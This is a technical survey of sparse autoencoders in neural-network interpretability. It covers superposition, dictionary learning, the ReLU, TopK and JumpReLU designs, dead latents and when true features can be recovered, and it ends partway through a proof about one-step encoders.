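# Sparse autoencoders and the features of neural networks: what larger dictionaries find and what they miss

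## Activations, features and sparse dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train to express the internal activity of a larger network as a sum of a few directions. It draws these directions from a learned list called a dictionary, which can have anywhere from a few hundred entries to many millions. Most work with sparse autoencoders is in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks such as the language models behind chatbots. Researchers hope that each direction will match one thing the larger network represents, such as a language or a famous person. How well this works depends partly on the size of the dictionary. A larger dictionary captures rarer and more specific things, but it also introduces errors of its own, and even very large dictionaries miss part of the network's activity.

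### Activations and neurons

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token position. One can picture it as a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

Many of the activations that researchers study come from the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe as a communication channel between layers. At each position the stream starts as an embedding, a vector that the model looks up for the token itself. Each layer takes the current vector as input and adds its own output:

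new activation = old activation + attention output + MLP output

The attention part brings in information from other positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. It consists of neurons, which each take a weighted sum of their inputs and apply a simple function to it, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon, a model in which 32 layers add to one vector of 4,096 numbers in this way.

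Some neurons can be interpreted individually, but others, called polysemantic neurons, respond to unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) gives the examples of a neuron in a vision model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. How much of a problem such neurons pose is disputed. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in October 2026 that most neurons can be interpreted as they are.

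A neuron can be polysemantic simply because the directions that carry properties of the input don't line up with the neurons' axes. Suppose two neurons carry two properties along perpendicular directions, at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. Both neurons then respond to both properties. As Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, no information is lost, and rotating the axes back separates the two properties. In the residual stream, the axes have no special standing, because rotating the whole stream, together with every matrix that uses it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

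The training objective can also favour mixed neurons. Bricken and colleagues imagine a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive properties, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron fires for only one property, the model's average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69.

Sparse autoencoders are motivated by the idea that a network may represent more properties than it has neurons, in which case it cannot give each property its own neuron. Explaining how the network could still represent them requires an account of how activations represent properties.

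### Features as directions

The usual account is the linear representation hypothesis. It treats an activation h as a weighted sum:

h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

Each wᵢ is a fixed direction in activation space and belongs to one feature, a property that the network itself represents. Each fᵢ is the value of that feature on the current input, where zero means the feature is absent. For a French sentence about a dog, the activation would be roughly a multiple of a "French" direction plus a multiple of a "dog" direction, plus other terms. Detecting French may take a complicated calculation, since the hypothesis requires only the last step, from feature values to activation, to be linear.

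The best-known early evidence that networks store features as directions came from word embeddings, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) also gives an engineering argument. A neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum, so it can extract a feature in a single step if that feature is stored as a direction. A feature stored in some other form would generally take more layers.

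It is unclear how much of a network the formula covers. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) separates a strong form, in which all features are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. It also notes that good evidence for one feature is no evidence for another. Days of the week are a standard counterexample to the strong form, because language models arrange them around a circle, which takes two dimensions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls a demanding version of the strong claim "almost certainly false" for these models, but finds plenty of support for treating many individual features as approximate directions. The formula is therefore best read as an approximation that leaves out an unknown amount, and any method built on it has the same limitation.

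### More features than dimensions

A space of m dimensions has room for at most m mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with m. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use this to store more features than they have dimensions, along directions that overlap slightly. The overlap causes interference, meaning that a reading along one feature's direction also includes a little of the others.

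Interference stays manageable if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which two on-off features share a single dimension, h = f₁ − f₂. A value of 1 is read as the first feature being on, −1 as the second being on, and 0 as neither. This reading fails only when both are on, because they cancel to 0. If each feature is on for 1% of inputs, independently of the other, the reading fails once in 10,000 inputs and captures about 99% of the variance of each feature. If each is on half the time, the reading is no better than guessing the average.

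It matters that the readout treats positive and negative values differently, as ReLU does, because a purely linear readout of the same number recovers at most half the variance, no matter how rare the features are.

Three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. Suppose each feature has strength 1 when it is on. When only the first is on, the readings along the three directions are 1, −½ and −½, and ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, which recovers the features exactly. When two are on, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so ReLU leaves the right features at half strength. When all three are on, their directions add up to zero, which is the same input as when none are on, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

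The same trade-off holds at realistic scale. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on the total overlap among n directions in m dimensions. For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, it implies an average squared overlap of at least about 0.00024 per pair. Suppose every active feature has strength 1 and the overlaps are as often positive as negative. At that bound, with all million features active, a reading along one direction would contain a signal of 1 and interference of around 16. With a hundred active, the interference would fall to about 0.16.

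*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features a network can store can be exponential in its number of neurons, even if later layers have to read the features linearly. This result is about capacity, so it can't be used to infer how many features a given trained network contains.

### Superposition in toy networks

Interpretability researchers had speculated about superposition before 2022. What Elhage and colleagues added was a setting in which they could watch it appear. They generated artificial inputs x made of n features, each equal to zero with some fixed probability and otherwise spread evenly between 0 and 1. A network then had to squeeze x into a smaller number of dimensions m and rebuild it:

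h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of the matrix W are the feature directions, so inspecting W after training shows which features the network kept and how they overlap. The training loss was the squared error, weighted by an importance the researchers assigned to each feature.

With five features and two dimensions, sparsity determined how many features the network represented and how it arranged them. When the features were dense, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The arrangement changed abruptly, like a phase change in physics. In a larger run, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the network represented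 about two features per dimension over a wide range of sparsity.

A version without the ReLU never did any of this, and the mathematics shows why. For equally important features, its loss behaves like

Σᵢ (1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

The first sum falls when the network represents another feature, and the second rises when directions overlap. In the linear network, the gain from an extra feature never outweighs the loss from overlap. With a ReLU, negative interference adds no loss as long as only one feature is on, and a negative bias b can also push small positive interference below zero. The sparser the features, the more often inputs have at most one feature on.

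When two features always occurred together and the network had room for only one, it stored a single direction for their combination. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) has since divided the same model's behavior into regimes in which the network stores no more features than it has dimensions, stores more than that but leaves some out, or stores them all.

These experiments show that ordinary training can produce superposition. They provide much less evidence about language models, because the researchers chose the features, made them sparse, and trained the network to do little except reproduce them. Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

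### Learning a dictionary

In a real language model, W is unknown. Researchers must infer both the directions and the feature values on each input from the activations alone. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) treats this as sparse dictionary learning, a much older problem that came out of research on vision.

In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, wanted to explain why certain cells in the mammalian visual cortex respond to edges at a particular place, angle and scale. They wrote each small patch of a photograph as a weighted sum of basis functions, which are themselves small patterns, and adjusted the patterns to minimise

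reconstruction error + λ × (a penalty for spreading activity over many patterns)

where λ sets how much sparsity counts. They trained 192 patterns on patches of 16 by 16 pixels, cut from ten photographs of natural scenery in the American northwest. Nearly all the patterns came out as localised, oriented edges and stripes, much like the preferences of the cortical cells. Principal component analysis, the standard method of the time, requires perpendicular components and had not produced this. Olshausen and Field also ran their method on artificial images that they had assembled from known sparse parts, and it found the parts, including ones that were not perpendicular.

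Their dictionary had fewer patterns than a patch has pixels, but the method allowed for more. A dictionary with more directions than the data has dimensions is called overcomplete, and superposition requires a dictionary of this kind. With an overcomplete dictionary, the same vector can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways. A follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), explains that the sparsity penalty resolves this ambiguity by selecting only the patterns necessary to represent a given input.

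Later work in compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, showed when such a choice gives the right answer. In *Robust Uncertainty Principles* (2004), Candes, Romberg and Tao considered how to recover a sparse signal from far fewer measurements than unknowns. Searching for the solution with the fewest nonzero entries would work in principle, but the number of combinations to check grows exponentially. They proved that minimising the sum of absolute values, a much easier calculation, almost always gives the same answer if the signal is sparse enough. Their *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements* (2005) extended the guarantee to noisy measurements, with an error at most proportional to the noise.

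These theorems assume that the directions are known, whereas dictionary learning on a language model has to find them too. A sparse autoencoder is one way to do this that scales to billions of activations.

### Concepts, features and latents

Each unit of a sparse autoencoder is called a latent. It has a direction, which is one entry in the dictionary, and a value on each input, which is usually zero. Many papers, including Bricken and colleagues', call latents "features". This presupposes that a latent matches something the network represents, which is the main question, so this report uses separate words for the two. Both differ from a concept, which is a category that people have, such as "Tuesday" or "legal text".

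A count of concepts, features or latents does not give a count of the other two. The days of the week are seven concepts, but if a model stores them as positions on a circle, they are arguably one two-dimensional feature. A sparse autoencoder might use four or forty latents to cover that circle. A network may also represent things for which people have no concept. Elhage and colleagues suggest, as an example, some chemical structure that helps predict how proteins fold.

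The number of latents is the easiest of the three to obtain and the least informative, because the experimenter sets it before training. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 latents on the same layer of 512 neurons, and the number of features in that layer was the same each time.

A layer may not have a definite number of features. Elhage and colleagues leaned towards defining a feature as a property that would reliably have its own neuron in a sufficiently large network, but admitted that this definition is slightly circular. Bricken and colleagues declined to say whether networks are really made of features or features are just a convenient description.

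Three measurements of a dictionary are less contentious. Dictionary size, or width, is the number of latents. The run that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely had 4,096, eight for every neuron. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input position. If three positions have 12, 20 and 28 active latents, L0 over those positions is 20. Unexplained variance is the squared reconstruction error as a share of the total variation in the data. Olshausen and Field's patterns left 10% of the variance of their images unexplained. Allowing more latents to be active at once generally lowers the unexplained variance, so neither L0 nor unexplained variance is very informative without the other.

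## How a sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder converts an activation into a list of latent values, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder converts the list back into an approximation of the activation. Training adjusts the weights of both parts so that the approximation is close and few latents are active. The decoder's weights after training are the dictionary.

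### The training loop

Researchers first collect activations by running the language model on ordinary text and storing the vector at one layer for many token positions. Bricken and colleagues ran their model on 40 million passages, took 250 positions from each, and shuffled the vectors so that each batch of 8,192 mixed many passages. They trained the autoencoder on about 8 billion vectors. The language model stays frozen throughout, and the text needs no labels.

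For each activation h, the autoencoder computes

z = ReLU(E(h − b) + c)

ĥ = Dz + b = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

The encoder matrix E has one row of weights for each latent. To compute each latent's value, the encoder multiplies the latent's row by the activation, adds an offset from c, and applies ReLU, which sets negative results to zero. The columns d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on of the decoder matrix D are the dictionary directions. The vector b starts near the middle of the data, so the latents only have to describe how an activation differs from a typical one.

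The loss then compares the reconstruction with the original:

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, which grows with the sum of the latent values, and λ sets its strength. An optimiser calculates how a small change to each weight would alter the average loss over the batch, then adjusts every weight slightly to lower that loss. Bricken and colleagues repeated this step a million times.

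As written, this loss can fall without the latent values becoming any sparser. Halving every latent value and doubling the length of every decoder direction leaves ĥ unchanged but halves the penalty. Training could repeat this without limit, and the penalty would stop encouraging sparsity. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by keeping every decoder direction at length 1. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, did the same in most of their runs, but in some they multiplied each latent value in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction, so that rescaling leaves the penalty unchanged.

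Another choice is whether the encoder and decoder share their directions. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used one matrix for both because they expected the direction that detects a feature to be much the same as the one that represents it. Bricken and colleagues let the two differ. In their dictionary, three latents for base64 text (data written as a string of letters and digits) had similar decoder directions, but their encoder directions were further apart, which makes an input for one latent less likely to activate the others. In a replication published alongside the paper by Bricken and colleagues, Neel Nanda found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder and decoder directions, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle.

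### Why an L1 penalty shrinks latent values

Researchers would prefer to penalise L0, the number of active latents, but L0 stays the same when a latent value falls from 0.5 to 0.4, so it provides no useful gradient for training. The L1 penalty does fall, so researchers use it as a substitute, as in compressed sensing.

The drawback is that L1 also charges for size. Take a single latent whose direction is correct and has length 1, and an activation that contains the feature at strength 1. If the latent's value is a, the loss is

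(1 − a)² + λa

The slope of the loss is −2(1 − a) + λ, which equals zero at a = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the loss is lowest at a = 0.9, even though a = 1 would reconstruct the activation perfectly. This systematic underestimation is called shrinkage.

For a feature of strength g, the same calculation gives g − λ/2. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, point out that every feature loses the same amount, and that features weaker than this amount get a latent value of zero. Weaker features therefore lose a larger share of their strength. With λ = 0.2, a strength of 10 falls by 1% to 9.9, a strength of 0.2 falls by half to 0.1, and any strength of 0.1 or less becomes zero.

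Gao and colleagues checked for shrinkage in trained autoencoders. They kept the decoder and the choice of active latents fixed, and searched for the latent values that gave the best reconstruction. For autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty, these values were larger on average than those the encoder produced. Autoencoders trained without the penalty did not show this bias. Correcting the values closed only part of the gap in reconstruction between the two types, so shrinkage can't be the only reason the L1 autoencoders did worse.

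### TopK and JumpReLU

Even without an L1 penalty, a ReLU doesn't separate weak features from interference well. Suppose a latent's reading is about 1 when its feature is present, but can reach 0.3 when the feature is absent. The ReLU lets the 0.3 through as a false positive. Lowering the latent's offset by 0.3 removes the false positive but also reduces the correct reading to 0.7. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) addressed this by choosing which latents to use separately from estimating their values. TopK and JumpReLU achieve something similar with simpler designs.

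A TopK encoder calculates all the readings, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero:

z = TopK(E(h − b))

The loss is then just the reconstruction error. It needs no sparsity penalty, which would cause shrinkage, and has no λ to tune, because k sets L0 directly. Gao and colleagues adapted the idea from earlier work on autoencoders and tested it on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. With 32,768 latents and the same L0, TopK reconstructed activations better than ReLU with an L1 penalty and about as well as the gated design. Its advantage over ReLU grew with dictionary size.

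TopK's main weakness is that it uses the same number of latents, k, for every token, whether the token is a comma or a technical term. Gao and colleagues call this "likely suboptimal". They also found that the weights adapt to the k used in training. Allowing slightly more latents after training still improved the reconstruction, but allowing many more made it substantially worse.

JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold θ. A reading passes through unchanged if it exceeds θ and otherwise becomes zero. In the example above, a threshold of 0.3 would remove the false positives and leave the correct reading at 1. The number of active latents can vary from one position to the next.

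Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, train JumpReLU with a penalty on L0 itself:

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ × (number of active latents)

With a single latent, keeping its full value g adds a penalty of λ, while dropping it adds g² to the error. It is therefore best to keep the latent whenever g is greater than √λ, without the reduction in value that an L1 penalty causes.

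The thresholds are hard to learn. For any one input, a tiny change in θ almost never alters which latents are active, so the loss stays flat and provides no gradient for training θ. But the average loss over all inputs does change, because a slightly higher threshold switches the latent off on inputs where its reading was just above θ. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate this effect from the inputs whose readings fall in a narrow window around the threshold. The threshold should rise if dropping the latent on these inputs would add less than λ to the error on average, and fall if it would add more. A window that is too narrow contains few examples and gives noisy estimates, while one that is too wide gives biased ones.

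They compared the designs on Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google, using dictionaries of about 131,000 latents. At the same L0, JumpReLU reconstructed activations better than the gated design, and as well as or slightly better than TopK. The latents of all three designs scored about equally well on human and automated ratings of interpretability. TopK and JumpReLU produced more latents that were active on over 10% of tokens. These latents tended to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary.

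JumpReLU offers less control over sparsity than TopK. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained a version of JumpReLU towards a target of 256 active latents while adding noise to the readings. The autoencoder had 122 active latents at one noise level and 30% more than the target at another. TopK can't miss its target in this way, though researchers still have to choose k.

### What a one-step encoder gives up

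ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU encoders all multiply the activation by a matrix once and then apply a simple rule. This is fast, but it can return the wrong latent values even if the dictionary is perfect.

The three directions at 120 degrees from the previous section are enough to show this. Written as coordinates, they are

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

Suppose the encoder and the decoder both use these directions, with no offsets. As before, a single active feature comes back exactly.

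When the first two features are both active at strength 1, the activation is h = d₁ + d₂ = (½, √3/2). The encoder returns ½, ½ and 0, so the decoder reconstructs only half of h, and the squared error is a quarter of h's squared length. Values of 1, 1 and 0 would reconstruct h exactly. Because the three directions add up to zero, any other exact solution adds the same number to all three of these values. This makes 1, 1 and 0 the only exact solution that uses just two latents and no negative values.

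Different encoder weights would not solve the problem. The first latent should return 1 for d₁, d₁ + d₂ and d₁ + d₃, so the dot products of its weights with d₂ and d₃ would both have to be zero. In a plane, only zero weights meet this condition, and a latent with zero weights returns the same value for every input. TopK and JumpReLU don't help, because they leave the readings they keep unchanged.

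*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves a general version of this result. When there are more features than dimensions and two or more features can be active at once, an encoder of this form can't recover every sparse combination, even where compressed sensing theory guarantees that recovery is possible.

A method that takes several steps can do better. In the example with two active features, subtracting the first reconstruction from h leaves a remainder whose readings are ¼, ¼ and −½. Adding these to the earlier values and setting negative results to zero gives ¾, ¾ and 0. The next round gives ⅞, ⅞ and 0, and further rounds approach the correct answer. When only one feature is active, the first round leaves no remainder, so the values stay correct.

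The drawback is that every activation needs its own series of calculations, and there may be billions of them. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes the sparse autoencoder as a form of amortised inference, meaning that training produces a single function that gives a quick, approximate answer for any input. The amortisation gap is the difference between this function's answers and the best available ones.

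It is less clear how much the gap matters in practice. O'Neill and colleagues generated artificial data from 16 features in 8 dimensions, with 3 active at a time. When each method had to learn the dictionary from scratch, the correlation between learned and true latent values was over 10% higher for an iterative sparse coding method than for the autoencoder. They then trained dictionaries of 16,896 latents on GPT-2 small. A language model wrote an explanation for each of 500 latents from each method, and a second instance used the explanation to predict when the latent would be active. The median score, where 1 is perfect, was about 0.6 for both an ordinary sparse autoencoder and the iterative method, and 0.83 for an encoder with one extra hidden layer. O'Neill and colleagues had not tuned the iterative method for a problem this large, and they do not explain why the extra layer helped.

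Bricken and colleagues favored a weak encoder because they worried that a more powerful method might extract features that the language model itself can't access. A one-step encoder closely resembles an MLP layer, so the model can probably access any feature that such an encoder extracts. O'Neill and colleagues reply that limiting the encoder this way is too restrictive, because a large model's activations result from many rounds of attention and MLP calculations. Their reply seems stronger for large models than for the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, but neither side has shown which of the extra features from a more powerful encoder the model actually uses.

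### Dead latents

A latent that is zero on every input normally gets no signal from the loss, because small changes to its weights don't change the reconstruction, so it may stay at zero for the rest of training. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it hasn't activated in 10 million tokens. When they took no countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died. Dead latents waste computation, worsen the reconstruction, and leave the dictionary with fewer working latents than its stated size.

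Latents die partly because of the activations the autoencoder is trained on. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in identical autoencoders, almost no latents were dead on GPT-2 but 72% were on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. It attributes the difference to outliers, unusually large values in the activations. If every activation contains the same large component, a latent whose random starting direction points against it will have a negative reading on every input, and ReLU will keep it at zero. With TopK, a latent can also die because others always have larger readings.

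Both kinds of death are visible before training begins. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, a single statistic of the activations predicted the initial death rates, with rank correlations of 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK. Some latents that TopK excludes recover later, when the competing latents shrink.

Bricken and colleagues dealt with dead latents by resampling them. At four points during training, they looked for latents that had been inactive for the previous 12,500 steps. They gave each one a new direction, copied from an input that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly, and set its encoder weights low so that it responded only weakly at first. Resampling helped but caused sudden jumps in the loss. In the finished dictionary of 4,096 latents, 168 were dead and another 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million.

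Gao and colleagues combined two gentler remedies. The first is tied initialisation, in which each latent's encoder and decoder directions start parallel, although training can later separate them. This probably helps because any latent with a positive reading initially adds a vector that points at least partly towards the activation. If the starting directions were unrelated, about half of these vectors would point away from the activation, and training would tend to suppress the latents that produced them.

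The second remedy is an auxiliary loss. The autoencoder first reconstructs the activation as usual, which leaves an error e = h − ĥ. It then takes the dead latents with the highest readings, typically 512 of them, and uses them to produce an estimate ê of that error. The total becomes

loss = |h − ĥ|² + α|e − ê|²

with α typically 1/32. Dead latents now receive a signal, and it pushes them towards whatever the rest of the dictionary is failing to capture. The extra term adds about 10% to the computing cost. With both remedies, only 7% of the latents were dead in a dictionary of 16 million that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4.

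Later results mostly support the auxiliary loss, with exceptions at low L0. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) used it on a dictionary of 9,216 latents for text embeddings from a Gemini model. With 64 latents active at a time, the average number of dead latents fell from 2,713 to 38, although the result varied considerably between runs. On artificial data, *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found that many latents still counted as dead when only about 15 were active at a time, though most of these dead latents activated occasionally. *Aligned Training* (2026) constrains the weights during training to stop latents from dying in the first place. It reports almost no dead latents without resampling or an auxiliary loss, compared with about 20% in standard ReLU autoencoders with 4,096 latents.

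### The first demonstrations, 2022–2023

Most of these refinements came after three early projects that persuaded researchers to use sparse autoencoders on language models. The first, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, was a 2022 interim report from the AI company Conjecture by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge. They built artificial activations from known features, each a random direction, with twice as many features as dimensions. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together.

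They scored a dictionary by finding the direction in it most similar to each true feature and averaging the cosine similarities. Somewhat to their surprise, an ordinary autoencoder with an L1 penalty recovered nearly all the directions. This worked for penalties across almost a tenfold range, and for dictionaries with one to eight times as many directions as there were features. When the penalty was too weak, the reconstruction was still good but the directions were wrong.

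Their results on a small six-layer language model were much less clear. On the artificial data, dead latents had appeared once the dictionary had more latents than the data had features, so the researchers hoped to use dead latents to estimate the number of features in a real model. Even their largest dictionaries had no dead latents, so they tentatively suggested that a model with 256 dimensions might hold more than 100,000 features. Sharkey later regretted publishing the number and suspected that the autoencoders had not trained for long enough. The contrast between GPT-2 and AlphaFold3 is another reason to doubt the estimate, since dead latents can result from outliers as well as from a shortage of features.

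In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues, whose project Sharkey supervised, applied the method to the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open language models. They trained each autoencoder on at most 50 million activations, which took less than an hour on one GPU.

They measured interpretability automatically. They gave GPT-4 passages that strongly activated a latent, and it wrote a description of what the passages had in common. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the latent's values on other passages, half of them strongly activating and half chosen at random. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual values. They compared the scores of 150 latents with those of 150 directions from each of four alternatives: the axes of the residual stream, random directions, principal component analysis, and independent component analysis, which looks for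 statistically independent components.

The latents scored much higher than all of these in the early layers of Pythia-70M. By layer 4 they scored about the same as independent component analysis, and in the final layer they had almost no advantage. Even in an early layer, the absolute scores were modest. The first five latents in the layer 1 dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The second latent's description, "actions performed by a subject or object", evidently did not help predict its values.

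Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the latents affected the model's behavior. They used sentences in which the model has to predict who receives something, such as "Alice gave a snack to", and changed the recipient's name. They then copied latent values from one version into the other. Changing the model's predictions by a given amount took fewer edits with latents than with principal components. But the dictionaries lost information, and replacing the layer 2 activations of Pythia-70M with their reconstructions raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 25 to 40.

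Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic studied a smaller model, a transformer with a single layer, in more detail. They chose it partly because it probably had fewer features than a larger model, and partly because each latent's effect on the output was almost linear and therefore easy to calculate. As they increased the dictionary size, broad latents divided into narrower ones.

One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active and 98% of those on which its value was above 5. No neuron responded mainly to Arabic script. When the researchers removed the latent's contribution, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text.

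They had chosen that example because it was easy to test. To assess more typical latents, one of the researchers rated latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The ratings, out of a maximum of 14, reflected how specific an explanation was and how well it fitted the inputs and the effect on the output. The examples covered the whole range of activation values, because many neurons seem to have a single meaning when only their strongest examples are shown. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. In an automated test, Anthropic's model Claude used explanations to judge which tokens a latent or neuron would make more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

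Bricken and colleagues also trained a dictionary on a copy of the transformer whose weights they had randomly shuffled. This copy has learned nothing, so any pattern in its latents must come from the text or from the method. Human raters scored the trained model's latents higher. But in an automated test like the one Cunningham and colleagues used, the shuffled model's latents had the higher median score. Many of them responded to only one token, which made them easy to describe and predict. Among latents that responded to more than one token, those of the trained model scored higher. A latent can therefore score high on the automated test just by following an obvious pattern in the text, even if the model has learned nothing.

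## When the true features can be recovered, and tests where they are known

Artificial data allow a more direct test than interpretability scores, because researchers choose the features and can compare them with those a trained dictionary finds. In idealised cases, researchers can also prove in advance whether the features can be recovered.

### Two kinds of match

A latent can match a feature in its direction or in its activity. Researchers usually compare directions by the cosine similarity between the latent's decoder direction and the feature's direction. To score a whole dictionary, *SynthSAEBench* pairs each latent with a different feature so that the total similarity is as high as possible, then takes the average. Each feature can count only once, so five latents that copy the same feature don't count as five successes.

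For activity, the latent is treated as a detector. Precision is the share of the latent's active inputs on which the feature is present. Recall is the share of the feature's inputs on which the latent is active. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a latent is active on 100 inputs, 80 of which contain the feature, and the feature occurs in 160 inputs in all. The latent's precision is then 0.8, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is about 0.62.

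Good reconstruction guarantees neither kind of match. Suppose two features have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and every input contains exactly one of them at strength 1. Consider a dictionary with three latents, where 0.71 stands for 1/√2:

u = (0.71, 0.71), v = (0.71, −0.71), w = (−0.71, 0.71)

The first feature equals 0.71u + 0.71v and the second equals 0.71u + 0.71w, so the reconstruction is perfect, but no latent has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with either feature. Because u is active on every input, its F1 is only 0.67 for each feature if the two are equally common. v is active exactly when the first feature is present, so its F1 for that feature is 1 even though its direction is wrong.

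The opposite mismatch is just as easy to produce. Suppose a latent has exactly the right direction for a feature that occurs on 1% of inputs at strength 1, but also has a value of 0.01 on half of the other inputs. Its precision is then about 2% and its F1 about 0.04, but the false positives add an error of only 0.5% of the feature's variance, so the reconstruction is barely worse.

Sparsity rules out the dictionary of u, v and w because it needs two latents for every input, while the true dictionary needs one. The classical theory of dictionary learning is about when sparsity is enough to rule out every wrong dictionary.

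### When only one sparse dictionary fits

Recovering the features is easier when the directions are known and only the feature values are missing. Suppose at most k features are active at once. If two different sets of values gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would leave at most 2k directions that, with nonzero weights, add up to zero. The values are therefore unique if no such combination exists.

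A limit on overlap ensures this. If the largest cosine similarity between any two directions, ignoring sign, is μ, the values are unique whenever

k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, the first section's lower bound on average overlap implies that μ is at least about 0.0155, so the guarantee can cover at most 32 active features. For random directions, the largest overlap would be closer to 0.11, and the guarantee would cover only about five.

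This condition is very strict because it guarantees recovery even for the worst possible combination of features. Compressed sensing gives a looser condition for directions that are spread out roughly like random ones. In the form that O'Neill and colleagues use, recovering k active features out of n takes roughly k log(n/k) dimensions. Ignoring the constant factor, 4,096 dimensions would be enough for about 500 active features out of a million.

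When the directions are unknown, the features must also occur in varied combinations. Suppose two features are active at a time, with varying strengths. All activations that contain features A and B lie in one plane, and all those that contain A and C lie in another. The two planes meet in a single line, which gives A's direction. A few activations from each pair are enough to identify its plane, since three random points would almost never share a plane through the origin.

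The simplest uniqueness theorems require data from every possible combination of active features. With 3,200 features, there are about 5 million combinations if two are active at a time and more than 10⁵¹ if 20 are. No real dataset could include all the combinations in the second case. In practice, each feature needs to appear in enough different combinations to be separated from the others.

Two features that always occur together fail this test. If they always have the same strength, the data contain only the sum d₁ + d₂. The directions d₁ + x and d₂ − x would produce the same activations for any vector x, so neither more data nor a better algorithm would help. A sparse method will normally use one latent for the sum, as the toy networks did when they had room for only one direction. If the strengths vary independently, the activations spread over part of a plane, but many pairs of directions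 can still reproduce them. Some inputs with only one of the features would resolve the ambiguity.

Even when the right dictionary is unique, training may not find it. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) note in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that dictionary learning is computationally intractable in general. The theorems also assume perfect reconstruction, but trained autoencoders always leave some variance unexplained.

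### The proof that a one-step encoder falls short

To extend the three-direction example to every case with more features than dimensions, O'Neill and colleagues compare two counts of dimensions.

Suppose a space of m dimensions contains n features, where m is smaller than n, and at least two features can be active at once. If we present each feature alone at strength 1 and record every latent's value before ReLU, we get an n-by-n table in which row i shows the values for feature i. For the output to be correct, the diagonal entries must equal 1 and the others must be zero or negative, so that ReLU sets them to zero.

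When features i and j appear together, latent j's reading is the sum of its readings for each feature alone, because the encoder's readings are weighted sums. Its reading for feature j is 1 and the total must also be 1, so its reading for feature i must be exactly zero. That reading can no longer be negative, as it could when feature i appeared alone and ReLU removed negative values. The same argument applies to every pair, so all off-diagonal entries are zero.

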